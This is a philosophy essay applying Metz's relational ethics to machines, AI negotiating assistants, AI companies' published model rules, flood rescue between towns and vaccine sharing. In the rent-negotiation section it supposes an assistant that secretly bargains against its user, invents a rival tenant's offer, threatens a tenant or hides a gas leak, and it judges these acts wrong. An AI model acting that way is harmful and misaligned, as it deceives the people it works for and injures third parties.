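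In both cases, Metz treats the machine as a tool. If a self-driving car doesn't stop for pedestrians, he blames the person who made it, or who let it onto the street despite having a duty to know its faults, rather than the car. On this view, the mother comes first because her daughter is close to her, not because the household robot is. The robot carries out the rescue that the daughter would otherwise have to attempt herself.

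### Who may direct the machine

The robot's designers have never met the mother, so they have no partial duty to save her. They can still have an impartial reason to build a robot that would. Metz thinks respecting people includes supporting the relationships they have formed. A family-first default supports this daughter's relationship with her mother. If the neighbours' robot has the same default, it supports their relationships too, and they come first at home even though they come second when they visit the daughter. The arrangement is less fair to people who can't afford a robot, because they only encounter one as visitors.

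If putting family first is only a default, someone must be able to change it. Metz thinks a parent may set a care robot to save a sickly child before the parent in a fire. That parent gives up only their own protection. An owner who set the robot to save her business partner before her mother would give up her mother's protection, so she presumably needs her mother's agreement. The default also doesn't settle whom the robot should save first when a married couple live with both their mothers. Each spouse has a duty to put their own mother first, and neither has a better claim to direct the robot.

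Much depends on who owns the nursing robot, which Metz doesn't specify. If the doctor bought it herself, she may have it sit with her own patient, just as she may stay late with him. If the hospital bought it for the whole ward, the other patients also have a claim to its time, and her tie to one patient gives her no more right to monopolize it than to move him up the transplant list. So it seems that a person's ties should guide a machine only as far as that person is entitled to direct it.

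### One rent negotiation, three readings

Commercial assistants make this harder, because several people can each direct part of what they do. Suppose Nomsa has just bought a flat and is renewing the lease of the tenant, Sipho, whom she has never met. He pays 6,000 rand a month, but she would like 7,000 and would spend the difference on maths lessons for her son. Sipho can afford 6,400 at most. If she insists on more, he and his children will have to leave, and they have nowhere else to go.

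Nomsa negotiates through her letting agency's assistant, which runs on an AI company's model. The agency's staff have looked after the building for fifteen years and know Sipho well. The table lists three readings of whose relationships should guide the assistant.

| Whose ties count | What the assistant seeks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's (Nomsa's) | 7,000, if she may put her son's lessons before Sipho's home | the answer depends on private facts about her life |
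| The deployer's (the agency's) | about 6,400, because the agency is close to Sipho | it works against its user, perhaps without her knowledge |
| Nobody's | about 6,400, because Sipho's need is greater | it acts as an arbitrator when she wanted a negotiator |

If the assistant inherits Nomsa's ties, it may do for her what she could permissibly do herself. Her son has a moderate interest in the lessons, while Sipho has an urgent interest in keeping his home. Metz considered the same combination of interests in his example of the son's shoes and the farmer's tool, and thought a parent can have sufficient reason to favour the child. But if Nomsa wanted the money for a slightly newer car, Sipho should come first. If Sipho were her brother, she would have a further reason to keep the rent low. The assistant would therefore need to know more about her life than negotiators usually ask. When the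 money is for Nomsa herself, it is also unclear how inheriting her ties would help her, since closeness may strengthen only her duties to others.

The agency's ties, by contrast, favour Sipho. Metz thinks that when nurses and fieldworkers form ties with research participants, the sponsor shares those ties. By the same reasoning, the staff's fifteen years with Sipho make the agency close to him, so its assistant should press Nomsa to accept what he can pay. This helps Sipho, but Nomsa believes the assistant is negotiating for her, so the agency is deceiving her unless it tells her otherwise. Sipho would also lose this protection if Nomsa switched to an agency that had never dealt with him, even though his needs would be the same. The agency could honour its tie to him more honestly by telling owners in advance that it won't help them raise rents beyond what long-standing tenants can pay.

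Suppose instead that the assistant has no ties and owes everyone only the impartial duties. Nomsa, her son and Sipho all matter, and Sipho's need is the greatest, so the assistant would again argue for about 6,400. It would do the same for any tenant in his position, not just one the agency knew. Most owners wouldn't want such a negotiator, and if it quietly left out Nomsa's demand for 7,000, it would deceive her too.

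But the AI company can fulfil its impartial duties without making the assistant neutral. It can limit what any user may have the assistant do to other people, and it can offer the same assistant to tenants. If Sipho had one as good as Nomsa's, both sides would have an advocate, as they do when two lawyers negotiate. But an owner is more likely than a poor tenant to pay for the better version, and this defence gets weaker as the gap between the two assistants widens. Scale also matters, because one owner who bargains hard takes a few hundred rand a month from one tenant, whereas an assistant that most of a city's owners use could raise rents across the city.

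Metz's chapter seems to fit best with letting the user's relationships guide the assistant, within limits that protect everyone. He wants the household robot to favour the owner's mother, but he wouldn't let a self-driving car run down a pedestrian to save its passengers. More than one party also has duties here. Nomsa is responsible for asking for 7,000, the agency for what it tells her about the assistant, and the AI company for what the assistant can do to tenants.

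### Months of use and paid service

Suppose Nomsa has talked to the same assistant every day for eight months and has come to think of the two of them as a team. If this makes them close, the assistant has an extra reason to put her before Sipho. The relationship has lasted some time, but its strength depends on identity and solidarity, and it is an open question whether a machine can have the attitudes these require.

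If the machine is only a tool, Nomsa's relationship would have to be with the people behind it, who have never heard of her. Her position is then much like that of the fan who adores a singer. The company can't rely on Metz's point about fieldworkers either, since none of its employees has got to know her.

Jecker and Atuire (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, use ubuntu to argue that people acquire duties towards social robots as these become part of human communities. They count Klara, a sick girl's robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, as a person because it can commune with others and has developed this capacity in excellent relationships. They deny this status to Adam, a robot in another novel, because it has no close ties to particular people, even though it is sentient and rational.

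On this view, a robot that had lived with a family for years might save the mother because of its own tie to her. Months of use could matter, but only if they made the machine part of someone's life the way Klara is. An assistant that has mostly drafted leases and reminded Nomsa about her tax return doesn't seem to qualify.

Counting use as closeness also creates a practical problem. If long use allowed a company's assistant to put users before strangers, the company could raise its users' priority by making the assistant more habit-forming, which would be an odd reason to give strangers' claims less weight.

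By contrast, OpenAI began in October 2025 to discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company's 2026 rules keep this aim. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on those rules, the model should encourage users' contact with the people around them, where this fits their goals, and should not replace human relationships. Metz's principle supports such a rule, since an assistant that drew Nomsa away from her son and friends would impede her capacity to relate communally.

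A paid role better explains why the assistant works for Nomsa than closeness does. OpenAI has compared its agents to consultants who work for a client within an agreed scope. A consultant has duties to a client from the first day, before they have any history, and most of these duties end with the contract. Closeness, by contrast, takes time to develop and can outlast any arrangement.

The role is therefore not a substitute for closeness. It gives the assistant a reason to negotiate for Nomsa and not for Sipho, but it doesn't make her interests more important than his in other matters. If Sipho writes during the negotiation that his daughter has stopped breathing, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance and explain how to help her until it arrives, even though only Nomsa is a client.

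The role also gives Metz little evidence that communal ties create partial duties. He notes at the end of his chapter that Kantians explain duties to particular people mainly through promises and accepting the benefits of cooperation. Metz suspects that this explanation doesn't cover all such duties, but it covers those in a service contract quite well.

### Declining to help, deceiving and harming

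An assistant can disadvantage Sipho in several ways, and Metz's principle doesn't treat them alike.

| What the assistant does | Kind of act | Verdict on Metz's principle |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't mention a cheaper flat across the road | declining to help | usually permissible, though his need is a reason to tell him |
| doesn't reveal that Nomsa would accept 6,500 | keeping a confidence | permissible in an ordinary negotiation |
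| invents a rival tenant who has offered 7,500 | deceiving | wrong, and the restriction forbids it if he could lose his home |
| threatens to get his sister deported unless he pays | subordinating and threatening harm | the restriction forbids it |

These verdicts are mostly inferences, since Metz doesn't discuss negotiations. Sipho has done nothing to Nomsa, so the restriction protects him. She may not threaten him herself, so she can't give the assistant permission to do it for her, and neither can the agency. All three readings therefore rule out the threat, though they differ on the rent.

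Keeping a confidence is different from deceiving. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives an example from OpenAI's latest rules. A user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. Her colleagues don't need to know about it to choose a restaurant, and they have no claim to the information.

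Silence can be worse when the other person needs the information. Suppose Nomsa tells the assistant that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, then asks it to get Sipho to sign the new lease without mentioning the leak. The assistant could do this without saying anything false, but by persuading him to stay in the flat, it would help expose his family to serious danger, which is more than declining to help them.

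The rent demand is harder to classify. If Sipho's lease has ended and he has no legal right to renew it, asking for more than he can pay seems closer to withholding a benefit than to harming him. If the law lets him stay at a regulated rent, an assistant that presses him to leave undermines a choice that is his to make. Shutting off his water to drive him out would harm him in either case.

Small lies are another difficult case. If the invented offer cost Sipho only fifty rand a month, it would be dishonest but hardly a very unfriendly act. It would then be pro tanto wrong, and Nomsa's tie to her son could in principle outweigh that wrong. Metz doesn't explain how much dishonesty a partial duty can excuse.

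The designers have a stronger reason than Nomsa to rule out such lies, because they are deciding how the assistant will treat thousands of tenants, not just one. They can't know in advance which tenants would lose fifty rand and which would lose their homes. So even if an owner could sometimes justify a small bluff, the company should probably not build an assistant that bluffs whenever an owner asks.

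### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules

Companies have to settle some of these questions when they decide how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of the behaviour the company wants, calls its assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A developer is a customer, such as the letting agency, that builds its own product on the model. OpenAI's description of the assistant as a tool is close to Metz's view of machines.

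The document sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. An email from Sipho that the assistant reads while working has no authority by default. The assistant can treat the email as information, but Sipho can't use it to direct the negotiation.

This chain ranks instructions, not people's interests. The agency outranks Nomsa because of its role, not because of a closer relationship, and someone who has used the system for three years has no more authority than a new user. Sipho is outside the chain, but that alone doesn't mean his home matters less than Nomsa's son's lessons.

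OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a task affects. 日本時事新聞 adds that these people include those who appear in the work and those who rely on its results, so Sipho counts as well as Nomsa.

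The revision is consistent with parts of all three readings. Nomsa directs the negotiation, which fits the view that her ties and goals should guide it. The agency can protect Sipho by restricting what she may ask for. This gives the agency control over the assistant, but it doesn't mean that the assistant takes on the agency's ties. The limits on harm and the value of care protect Sipho regardless of who knows him, as the impartial duties do.

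However, OpenAI says the model should not decide for itself who ought to get a benefit. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, substitutes its own judgment for people's. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, so it could tell Nomsa that 7,000 would probably cost Sipho his home and ask whether she wants to continue. It shouldn't secretly bargain for less, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it also shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

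A stored memory could help the assistant respect Nomsa's own ties. If she had once mentioned that a tenant was her brother, it could ask whether she wants to bargain as hard with him as with anyone else. But under the revised document, GPT should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred. The assistant shouldn't assume two people are close just because they share a surname.

OpenAI's rule on side effects fits Metz's theory less well. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. OpenAI also moved the rule from the root level, where nobody in a conversation can override it, to the user level, where the user can. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

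On Metz's theory, Nomsa's permission can't make it acceptable for the assistant to ruin Sipho. A mother can release her daughter from a duty the daughter owes her, but Nomsa can't give up protections that the assistant's makers owe to Sipho. Her permission may still settle whether the assistant should spend her money or delete her files.

Other rules would still protect Sipho from some of what she might permit. Mowshowitz notes that the root level now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private information, which would cover publishing his medical records. A lawful act that makes him lose his home is less clearly covered, and the model needs guidance on such cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases.

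Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to Metz's restriction. Its standards for good professional work include not harming or deceiving third parties on a client's behalf, so Nomsa's approval wouldn't make the invented offer acceptable. The constitution also asks Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes, and distinguishes this from intervening to prevent harm it hasn't been asked to address. Claude could therefore negotiate for Nomsa without having to find Sipho a cheaper flat.

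Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For Metz, either could work for directing a tool, provided that its builders respect both Nomsa and Sipho. He would judge the builders partly by what the assistant actually does to tenants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

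## One community against another

In the rent negotiation, Nomsa's tie to her son gave her a reason to ask for more, and Sipho's ties to his children gave him the same kind of reason to resist. Whole communities can be in this position. Suppose two neighbouring towns need water from the same river during a drought. If closeness gives people in one town a reason to put their own farms first, it gives people in the other town an equally good reason to do the same, and both councils can cite ubuntu in their defence.

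Group identity also raises a difficulty. A daughter can think of herself and her mother as a "we" without thinking about anyone else, but members of a town or nation often see themselves as a "we" partly by contrast with their neighbours. Hostility towards outsiders can therefore bring them closer together. If closeness strengthens duties, a mayor could increase what his people owe one another by stirring up hatred of the next town.

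Metz's theory rules out a group's hatred of outsiders, though not the closeness among members that results from it, because an "us versus them" attitude is discordant. In his chapter in Boisen and Murray's collection *Distributive Justice Debates in Political and Social Thought* (2016), he gives the example of serving white people before black people in a queue. A town may hold its own festivals and look after its own residents, but may not treat its neighbours with contempt.

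A narrow "we" can also lead people to ignore ties they have. In *Covid-19 vaccine, apartheid and xenophobia*, Tumwine (2021) recalls that neighbouring countries supported South Africa's liberation struggle, and that people from those countries later suffered a wave of xenophobia there. Attacking innocent migrants would be wrong even without this history, but Metz thinks countries that have shown each other solidarity have extra reason to help each other, even without a treaty. South Africa therefore arguably owed these migrants more than it owed other foreigners.

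### Outsiders and visitors

Some African writers have described moralities in which outsiders count for very little. In his chapter on war, Metz quotes Godwin Sogolo's observation that a group may strongly approve of a member who lies to an outsider, or even kills one. Sogolo doesn't quite defend this attitude, but Francis Kasoma comes closer when he writes that whatever strengthens the family, clan or ethnic group is generally good. Taken literally, this would allow a town to steal its neighbours' water.

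Metz replies by pointing to African hospitality, which Gyekye attributes to a belief that all human beings have dignity. This evidence about what people believed is compatible with Sogolo's observation, however, because the same village could feed a traveller and raid cattle in the next valley. Metz's better argument is philosophical. If only existing relationships mattered, people would be permitted to attack a stranger in a distant country for selfish gain, and he thinks no plausible morality allows that.

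Gyekye's appeal to common humanity goes further than hospitality. Jecker and Atuire (2021), in *Out of Africa*, quote his explanation of the Akan maxim that humanity has no boundaries. A farmer must stop cultivating at the edge of his land to avoid trespassing on someone else's, but there is no such boundary to cultivating friendship and fellowship, because all human beings belong to one kind.

This is a good reason to think outsiders have claims on us, but it doesn't show that their claims are as strong as those of our own people. A village that feeds a visitor for a week, for example, doesn't usually give him a field. We could become friends with anyone, but friendship takes time, so nobody can be equally close to everyone. Metz can therefore accept Gyekye's saying and still hold that a town may put its own farms first when both towns need water equally.

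### One home, two homes or none

What the principle recommends also depends on which community a person belongs to. Imagine that a flood threatens North Bank and South Bank, two towns on opposite sides of a river. Each town has a market hall and a clinic. Losing a hall would be a loss of 1, and losing a clinic a loss of 2. Each town has one crew, which has time either to save its own town's hall or to close a floodgate that protects the other town's clinic. Neither crew can reach the gate that protects its own town's clinic.

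A lifelong resident of North Bank has to weigh a loss of 1 at home against a loss of 2 across the river. Her crew should save the hall if closeness makes losses at home count more than twice as much, and close the gate if it makes them count less than that. Metz gives no figure, but he limits what she may do for her town, so she may not save the hall by pumping water into South Bank's houses. In a chapter on reporting wars, he denies that his ethic supports patriotic journalism, because people can't genuinely share a way of life if they are misled. North Bank's radio station therefore shouldn't tell listeners that South Bank is safe when it isn't.

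Suppose that one member of North Bank's crew grew up there but has lived in South Bank for twenty years. If she is equally close to both towns, she should choose between them impartially and save the clinic, because losing it would be the greater loss. She may still favour both towns over a third. If she were more than twice as close to North Bank as to South Bank, she might have to save the hall instead. Her ties to both towns also put her in a good position to arrange cooperation between them, unless each thinks she is working for the other.

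An engineer from far away, with his own crew, has no tie to either town, so North Bank's reason to favour itself isn't a reason for him to favour it. He should save a clinic before a hall, whichever town the clinic is in. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, similarly argues that people may sometimes put themselves or their friends first, but that this permission doesn't extend to outside rescuers who would lose nothing.

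An arbiter might also have to divide money between the towns after the flood. Metz proposes that a state should distribute resources roughly as a good family would. A family with one child who is gifted at the piano and another who has a disability should give all its children comparable shares, with something extra for these two. By analogy, a regional government should rebuild both towns, spending somewhat more on whichever is worse off and perhaps also on an unusually promising school. This gives the government more guidance than a general duty to respect everyone, but leaves open how much extra to give.

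### When both towns favour their own

If both crews save their own halls, both towns lose their clinics. The table shows the total loss to each town.

| | South Bank saves its own hall | South Bank saves North Bank's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **North Bank saves its own hall** | North Bank 2, South Bank 2 | North Bank 0, South Bank 3 |
| **North Bank saves South Bank's clinic** | North Bank 3, South Bank 0 | North Bank 1, South Bank 1 |

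Whatever South Bank does, North Bank loses 1 less by saving its own hall, and the same is true for South Bank. But each town loses 2 if both favour their own, and only 1 if they help each other.

The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this against common-sense morality, first in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and then in *Reasons and Persons*. In one example, two parents can each benefit their own child or enable the other parent to benefit theirs somewhat more. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. According to Adams's *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?* (1989), Parfit thought that self-interest and consequentialism were also self-defeating in some ways, but that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms" as a result.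 Selfish people may not care that they all do worse, but a morality is supposed to be something everyone can follow.

Metz's principle has this problem only if closeness counts for enough. Suppose people in North Bank count each loss at home five times. If both towns favour their own, the weighted loss is 5 × 2 + 2 = 12. If both help each other, it is 5 × 1 + 1 = 6. So even by North Bank's own partial standard, the towns would do better to help each other. But if losses at home counted only one and a half times, each crew would have more reason to save the other town's clinic, and the problem would disappear. In general, the problem arises when a town could do more good by helping its neighbour than by helping itself, but not enough to outweigh closeness, so it arises more often the more closeness counts.

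Metz might reply that people should honour their relationships instead of promoting them. This reply is less convincing here than it was for promises, because the people who suffer when North Bank stands by its own members are largely the people of North Bank.

Parfit thought common-sense morality should change so that, when favouring one's own would be self-defeating in this way, people do what best achieves everyone's aims for their own people, provided enough others do the same. Metz's principle seems to support something similar, since identifying with others includes coordinating with them. If the two councils can talk, they should agree to save each other's clinics. Their duties to their own residents support the agreement because it halves each town's losses. If South Bank kept the agreement and North Bank broke it, North Bank would be exploiting people who had trusted it.

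But suppose the phone lines are down, so North Bank's crew can't influence South Bank's. Saving the hall is then better for North Bank whatever South Bank does. Saying that the crew has a duty to cooperate doesn't explain why that duty outweighs its duty to its own town. Appealing to a wider "we" helps only if the towns already form one. After decades of shared work and marriages across the river, a loss on the other side might count almost as much as one at home, and both crews would close the gates without an agreement. If the towns have hardly dealt with each other, the prospect of a better relationship doesn't give them that closeness during the flood. Forming a wider "we" is therefore good advice for the years before a flood, but during one it mostly restates the problem.

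A wider "we" can also leave people out. If the two towns saved both clinics by diverting the river into a village downstream, their cooperation would not help the villagers.

### A small people and a large one

In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz considers a conflict in which only one side is innocent, unlike the flood, where both towns are. Foreign powers enslave a small sub-Saharan people and force them to mine minerals for foreign economies. When the enslaved people rise up, Metz thinks an automated weapon should help them, regardless of how many people are on each side.

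Utilitarianism might imply the opposite. Suppose slavery takes 1,000 units of well-being from each of 10,000 people, and cheap minerals give 1 unit to each of 20 million people. The gains total 20 million units and the losses 10 million. If there were no other effects, utilitarians would have to favour keeping these people enslaved and putting down their revolt.

Metz's verdict rests on the restriction, which forbids slavery, and on the exception that permits force against those responsible, rather than on closeness. An engineer who has never met any of the enslaved people should still program the weapon to help them. So should an engineer from one of the foreign powers, even if her parents would lose their jobs without the minerals. If closeness decided the matter, she might have to side with her parents. Closeness can only give some countries more reason than others to help the rebels.

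The weapon may not attack people on the larger side indiscriminately, since the 20 million include children and people who have no idea where the minerals come from. In his war chapter, Metz approves of Nelson Mandela's decision to begin with sabotage against the apartheid state, after peaceful methods had failed and with orders to avoid loss of life. But he thinks attacks on people who weren't responsible for apartheid were unjustified. So siding with the oppressed regardless of numbers doesn't mean killing any number of innocent people to free them.

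Metz presents the case as one about group rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the Organization of African Unity adopted in 1981, gives rights to peoples as well as individuals. Under Article 20, a people has a right to be free from domination and to resist it. Other articles cover natural resources, development and a suitable environment, so the mining would violate more than one of the people's rights.

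The verdict may not need group rights, because enslaving any one of these people would already be wrong. Group rights matter more when nobody suffers such an obvious injury. Metz imagines a group that thinks itself superior and undermines another people's culture so gradually that its members always have time to adjust. None of them loses the ability to make decisions about their lives, but what the group does still seems wrong. Metz also notes that Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", thought of it as an attack on a people and not merely on many persons. It could include destroying their way of life.

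Since the 2022 principle starts from individuals, it is harder to see how it can support the rights of a group. Metz suggests extending respect for people's relationships to the communities they have formed. This protects the small people's language and customs without treating the people as a being with a capacity of its own. The foreign powers have formed communities too, but respecting a community needn't include respecting its slaveholding, just as one can respect the friendships within a gang without respecting its robberies.

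Group rights can also conflict. Metz thinks "a people" in the Charter probably means a nation, or perhaps a country. If a minority lives above a country's only copper deposit, the minority and the whole nation might both claim a people's right to the copper. Closeness can't settle the matter because each group is close to its own members.

If domination has already happened, its victims may also have a claim to compensation. Lougheed and Metz (2025) argue in *Advancing global economic justice in the face of race* that the communal ethic forbids a racist world order and, if one arises, requires compensation for its victims. The foreign powers would therefore owe compensation to the people they enslaved, even if the two sides had never been close.

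### Favouring compatriots

Most of a country's citizens never meet, which makes it hard to say how close they are on Metz's measure. A woman near a border may have traded for years with people on the other side while knowing nobody in her own capital. If only her personal history counted, she would often owe more to the foreigners. Metz speaks of whole countries identifying with each other, so he seems to allow closeness between people who haven't met, but he doesn't explain how much of it each citizen shares.

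*Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller 2005) relies less on personal history. Miller thinks special duties arise from attachments that are valuable in themselves and don't depend on injustice. He argues that national communities qualify because people value their national identity for its own sake and because it helps them pursue democracy and social justice together. This explains why the woman might owe something to a pensioner in the capital whom she will never meet. Miller's account also gives more weight to relationships themselves than Metz's 2022 theory does.

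The two views are close on what countries may do. Miller thinks a country may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to benefit its own citizens greatly, but may give its citizens' interests extra weight when deciding whom to help. Both philosophers would therefore forbid enslaving foreigners to pay for hospitals at home, but would allow a country to spend more on its own hospitals than on hospitals abroad.

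Miller and Metz may disagree about emergencies. Miller thinks a country has only a comparatively weak duty to help outsiders when those responsible for protecting them have failed, and that social justice at home generally comes first. Metz seems to give outsiders a stronger claim when their needs are urgent and needs at home are not, especially since compatriots are usually less close than family. Neither has a complete ranking. Miller grants that no simple rule determines which comes first when domestic justice conflicts with fairness in trade or environmental cooperation.

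### Vaccines for one's own country

The distribution of Covid-19 vaccines was a practical test of partiality between countries. Jecker and Atuire report that by January 2021, some rich countries had secured enough doses to vaccinate their populations many times over, while South Africa had secured 22.5 million doses for 60 million people. By the start of 2022, rich countries had vaccinated 70 per cent of their people and poor countries 4.6 per cent, according to *Rethinking solidarity towards equity in global health* (Atuire and Hassoun, 2023).

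Jecker and Atuire use ubuntu to argue against "vaccine nationalism", the view that each nation should invest only or mostly in its own citizens. They think the virus revealed a vulnerability that all human beings share, which makes humanity as a whole a "we". They propose that international distributors give priority to countries that:

- have little ability to obtain vaccines
- have a high risk of infection, for example because of crowding or poor sanitation
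- have a high risk of severe disease or death

These criteria are for arbiters such as COVAX, the partnership that bought vaccines for many countries and subsidised them for poorer ones. COVAX had no citizens of its own to favour. Jecker and Atuire allow national governments to be less impartial. They say rich countries should keep looking after their own people while joining COVAX and sharing some of their doses.

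An example with invented numbers shows how far Metz's principle would support this. Suppose a rich country and a poor one each have 2 million people at high risk and 8 million at low risk. The rich country has enough vaccine for 10 million people, and the poor country has none. Preventing one death takes 100 vaccinations among people at high risk and 10,000 among people at low risk.

The rich country's first 2 million vaccine courses could save 20,000 lives in either country. Since the needs are equal, the rich country should put its own citizens first because they are closer. The next 2 million could save another 20,000 people in the poor country, but only 200 among low-risk citizens at home. Keeping them would be justified only if a citizen's life counted more than a hundred times as much as a foreigner's. A daughter could justify saving her mother before fourteen strangers with a far smaller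 weighting, and most citizens are not nearly that close to each other. So the rich country should vaccinate its own high-risk people, then the poor country's, and only then the rest of its own population.

Buying several times as many doses as a country needs is worse than being slow to share. A government had some reason to order extra, since early orders helped pay for vaccine development and nobody knew which vaccines would work. But if it kept a large surplus after learning that its vaccines worked, while people elsewhere died without any, it would be putting its citizens' trivial interests before strangers' urgent ones. It might even be acting discordantly, since buying up scarce doses with no thought for those who will go without expresses indifference to their good.

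The three criteria can also conflict. A poor country with a young population may have little access to vaccines but a fairly low risk of deaths, while a somewhat richer one has better access but many more old people. Jecker and Atuire don't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, but they show that need can be hard to measure fairly. Many plans put health workers first, but allocating doses by the number of health workers would give the least to countries with the weakest health systems. Giving health workers priority could also put them ahead of market traders, who meet hundreds of people a day with less protection.

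Jecker and Atuire also argue that sharing benefits rich countries. In a May 2021 article, they imagined a dangerous variant emerging in South Africa because vaccines hadn't reached enough people, and then spreading around the world. Later that year, southern African countries detected the Omicron variant, and rich countries responded by shutting out travellers from the region, as Tumwine describes. If sharing prevents such variants, a government may have reason to share even if it cares only about its own citizens. But it would lose this reason if a vaccine worked against every variant, even though people without the vaccine would still need it.

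The argument from mutual benefit is also weaker here than for the two towns, because rich and poor countries don't have equal power to help or hurt each other. Poor countries do have something to offer, such as virus samples. In 2006, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu virus samples after an American company used Indonesian samples to develop a vaccine without giving Indonesians access to it. But a rich country that expects to be able to buy vaccines in the next pandemic may gain little from promising to share them.

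Ewuoso concludes in *What COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution Disparity Reveals About Solidarity* that accounts of solidarity should allow for people's loyalty to their own group instead of expecting them to sacrifice it. The order of vaccination above does this, since it lets each country protect its own most vulnerable people first. Atuire and Hassoun doubt that voluntary solidarity can work, and the mpox outbreaks of 2022 and 2023 provide some evidence for their view. Rich countries again secured vaccines through their own contracts while African countries with higher death rates struggled to get any, according to *Reframing pandemic preparedness*. A binding agreement would help, but rich countries would have to sign it partly out of duty to people in poorer countries, not only because they expect to gain.

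## Whether the principle yields a determinate ranking

The difference in need was so great that the rich country could decide who should get its vaccines without knowing exactly how close its citizens are to one another. When competing claims are more equal, the answer depends on how one combines need with closeness. Metz never sets out a complete method for combining them, but his writings contain most of what such a method requires.

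### A procedure assembled from Metz's writings

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. Exclude options that treat innocent people in a very unfriendly way. | Metz states this, with the word "normally" |
| 2. Keep discordant acts that are necessary to stop a comparable or greater wrong. | Metz states this, in slightly different versions |
| 3. If every option seriously harms an innocent person, keep only the least discordant. | reconstruction from his verdict that a car should hit one pedestrian instead of two |
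| 4. Grade what each person stands to gain as trivial, moderate or urgent. | Metz uses these levels but doesn't define them |
| 5. Give extra weight to people close to the agent. | Metz states this, without saying how much |
| 6. Ignore personal ties when distributing public goods. | Metz states this for state officials |
| 7. Choose the option with the greatest total weight. | reconstruction |

The exclusions come before the weighing because they rest on Metz's restriction, but he says only that it "normally" applies. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a million others, we couldn't tell from the procedure whether the exclusion still applied.

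Metz's verdicts rule out a strict order between need and closeness, in which the lower consideration only breaks ties. Such an order would avoid weighing, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, mentions John Rawls's strictly ordered principles as one of the few moral views that seem to involve no hard choices. But if need always came first, a father could never buy his son shoes while a stranger needed a farming tool, and Metz thinks he sometimes may. If closeness always came first, the father could buy the boy another toy instead of the tool, which Metz doesn't accept. So there has to be some rate at which need and closeness trade off, and Metz doesn't give one.

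### A grandmother's roof and a brother's course

A determinate ranking compares every pair of options. Suppose Lindiwe has saved 10,000 rand. Her grandmother, who raised her, needs that much to repair a leaking roof, and her brother needs it for the last term of his nursing course. He grew up with their father in another city, but for the past three years he and Lindiwe have shared a flat and looked after each other. Half the money would be no use to either of them, and both interests are moderate. Her tie to her grandmother has lasted longer, but her tie to her brother is stronger. After a week's thought, she still can't say that either has the better claim.

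Neither claim seems stronger, but they don't seem equal either. Suppose the roofer offers to clear the gutters at no extra charge, which makes the roof option slightly better. If the claims had been exactly equal, this would decide the matter in the roof's favor, but Lindiwe is as torn as before. This is the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it back to the 1950s. Had she been choosing between twin nieces who were equally close to her and wanted the same textbook, a slightly greater need on one side would have settled the matter.

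The ranking may be complete, with one claim stronger than the other, and Lindiwe may not know enough to tell which. The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this explanation of hard choices. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes an example she uses. Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows all there is to know about which tastes better to her. She may still find neither tastier, and adding whipped cream to the pie may not change that.

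This is less convincing for Lindiwe. People have authority about their own tastes, but not about whose moral claim is stronger, so she could know every ordinary fact and still miss the moral answer. Wang nevertheless thinks such choices are hard in themselves, and cites Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French to fight the Nazis. Even if the student had known exactly what he would achieve in each place, he wouldn't have known how to weigh one against the other.

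If ignorance isn't the explanation, the claims may be incomparable, meaning that no comparative relation holds between them. Chang thinks that options like these are more often "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument can be applied to a series of ever smaller roof repairs, ending with one new tile. Finishing the nursing course is clearly more important than a single tile, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, every larger repair in the series, including the full one, is also comparable with the course.

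In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". Similar reasoning would show that there are no heaps of sand, since one grain isn't a heap and adding a single grain never seems to make one.

Vagueness might also explain Lindiwe's difficulty. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Likewise, either one of her relatives has the stronger claim or their claims are equal, but it may be indeterminate which of these is true. This is plausible for Metz's principle, since he doesn't define "close" or "moderate" precisely. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't be used to distinguish incomparability from this sort of vagueness. The philosopher John Broome argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, the general term for pairs in which neither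 option is better and they aren't equally good. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle he relies on, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* describes a model that allows both.

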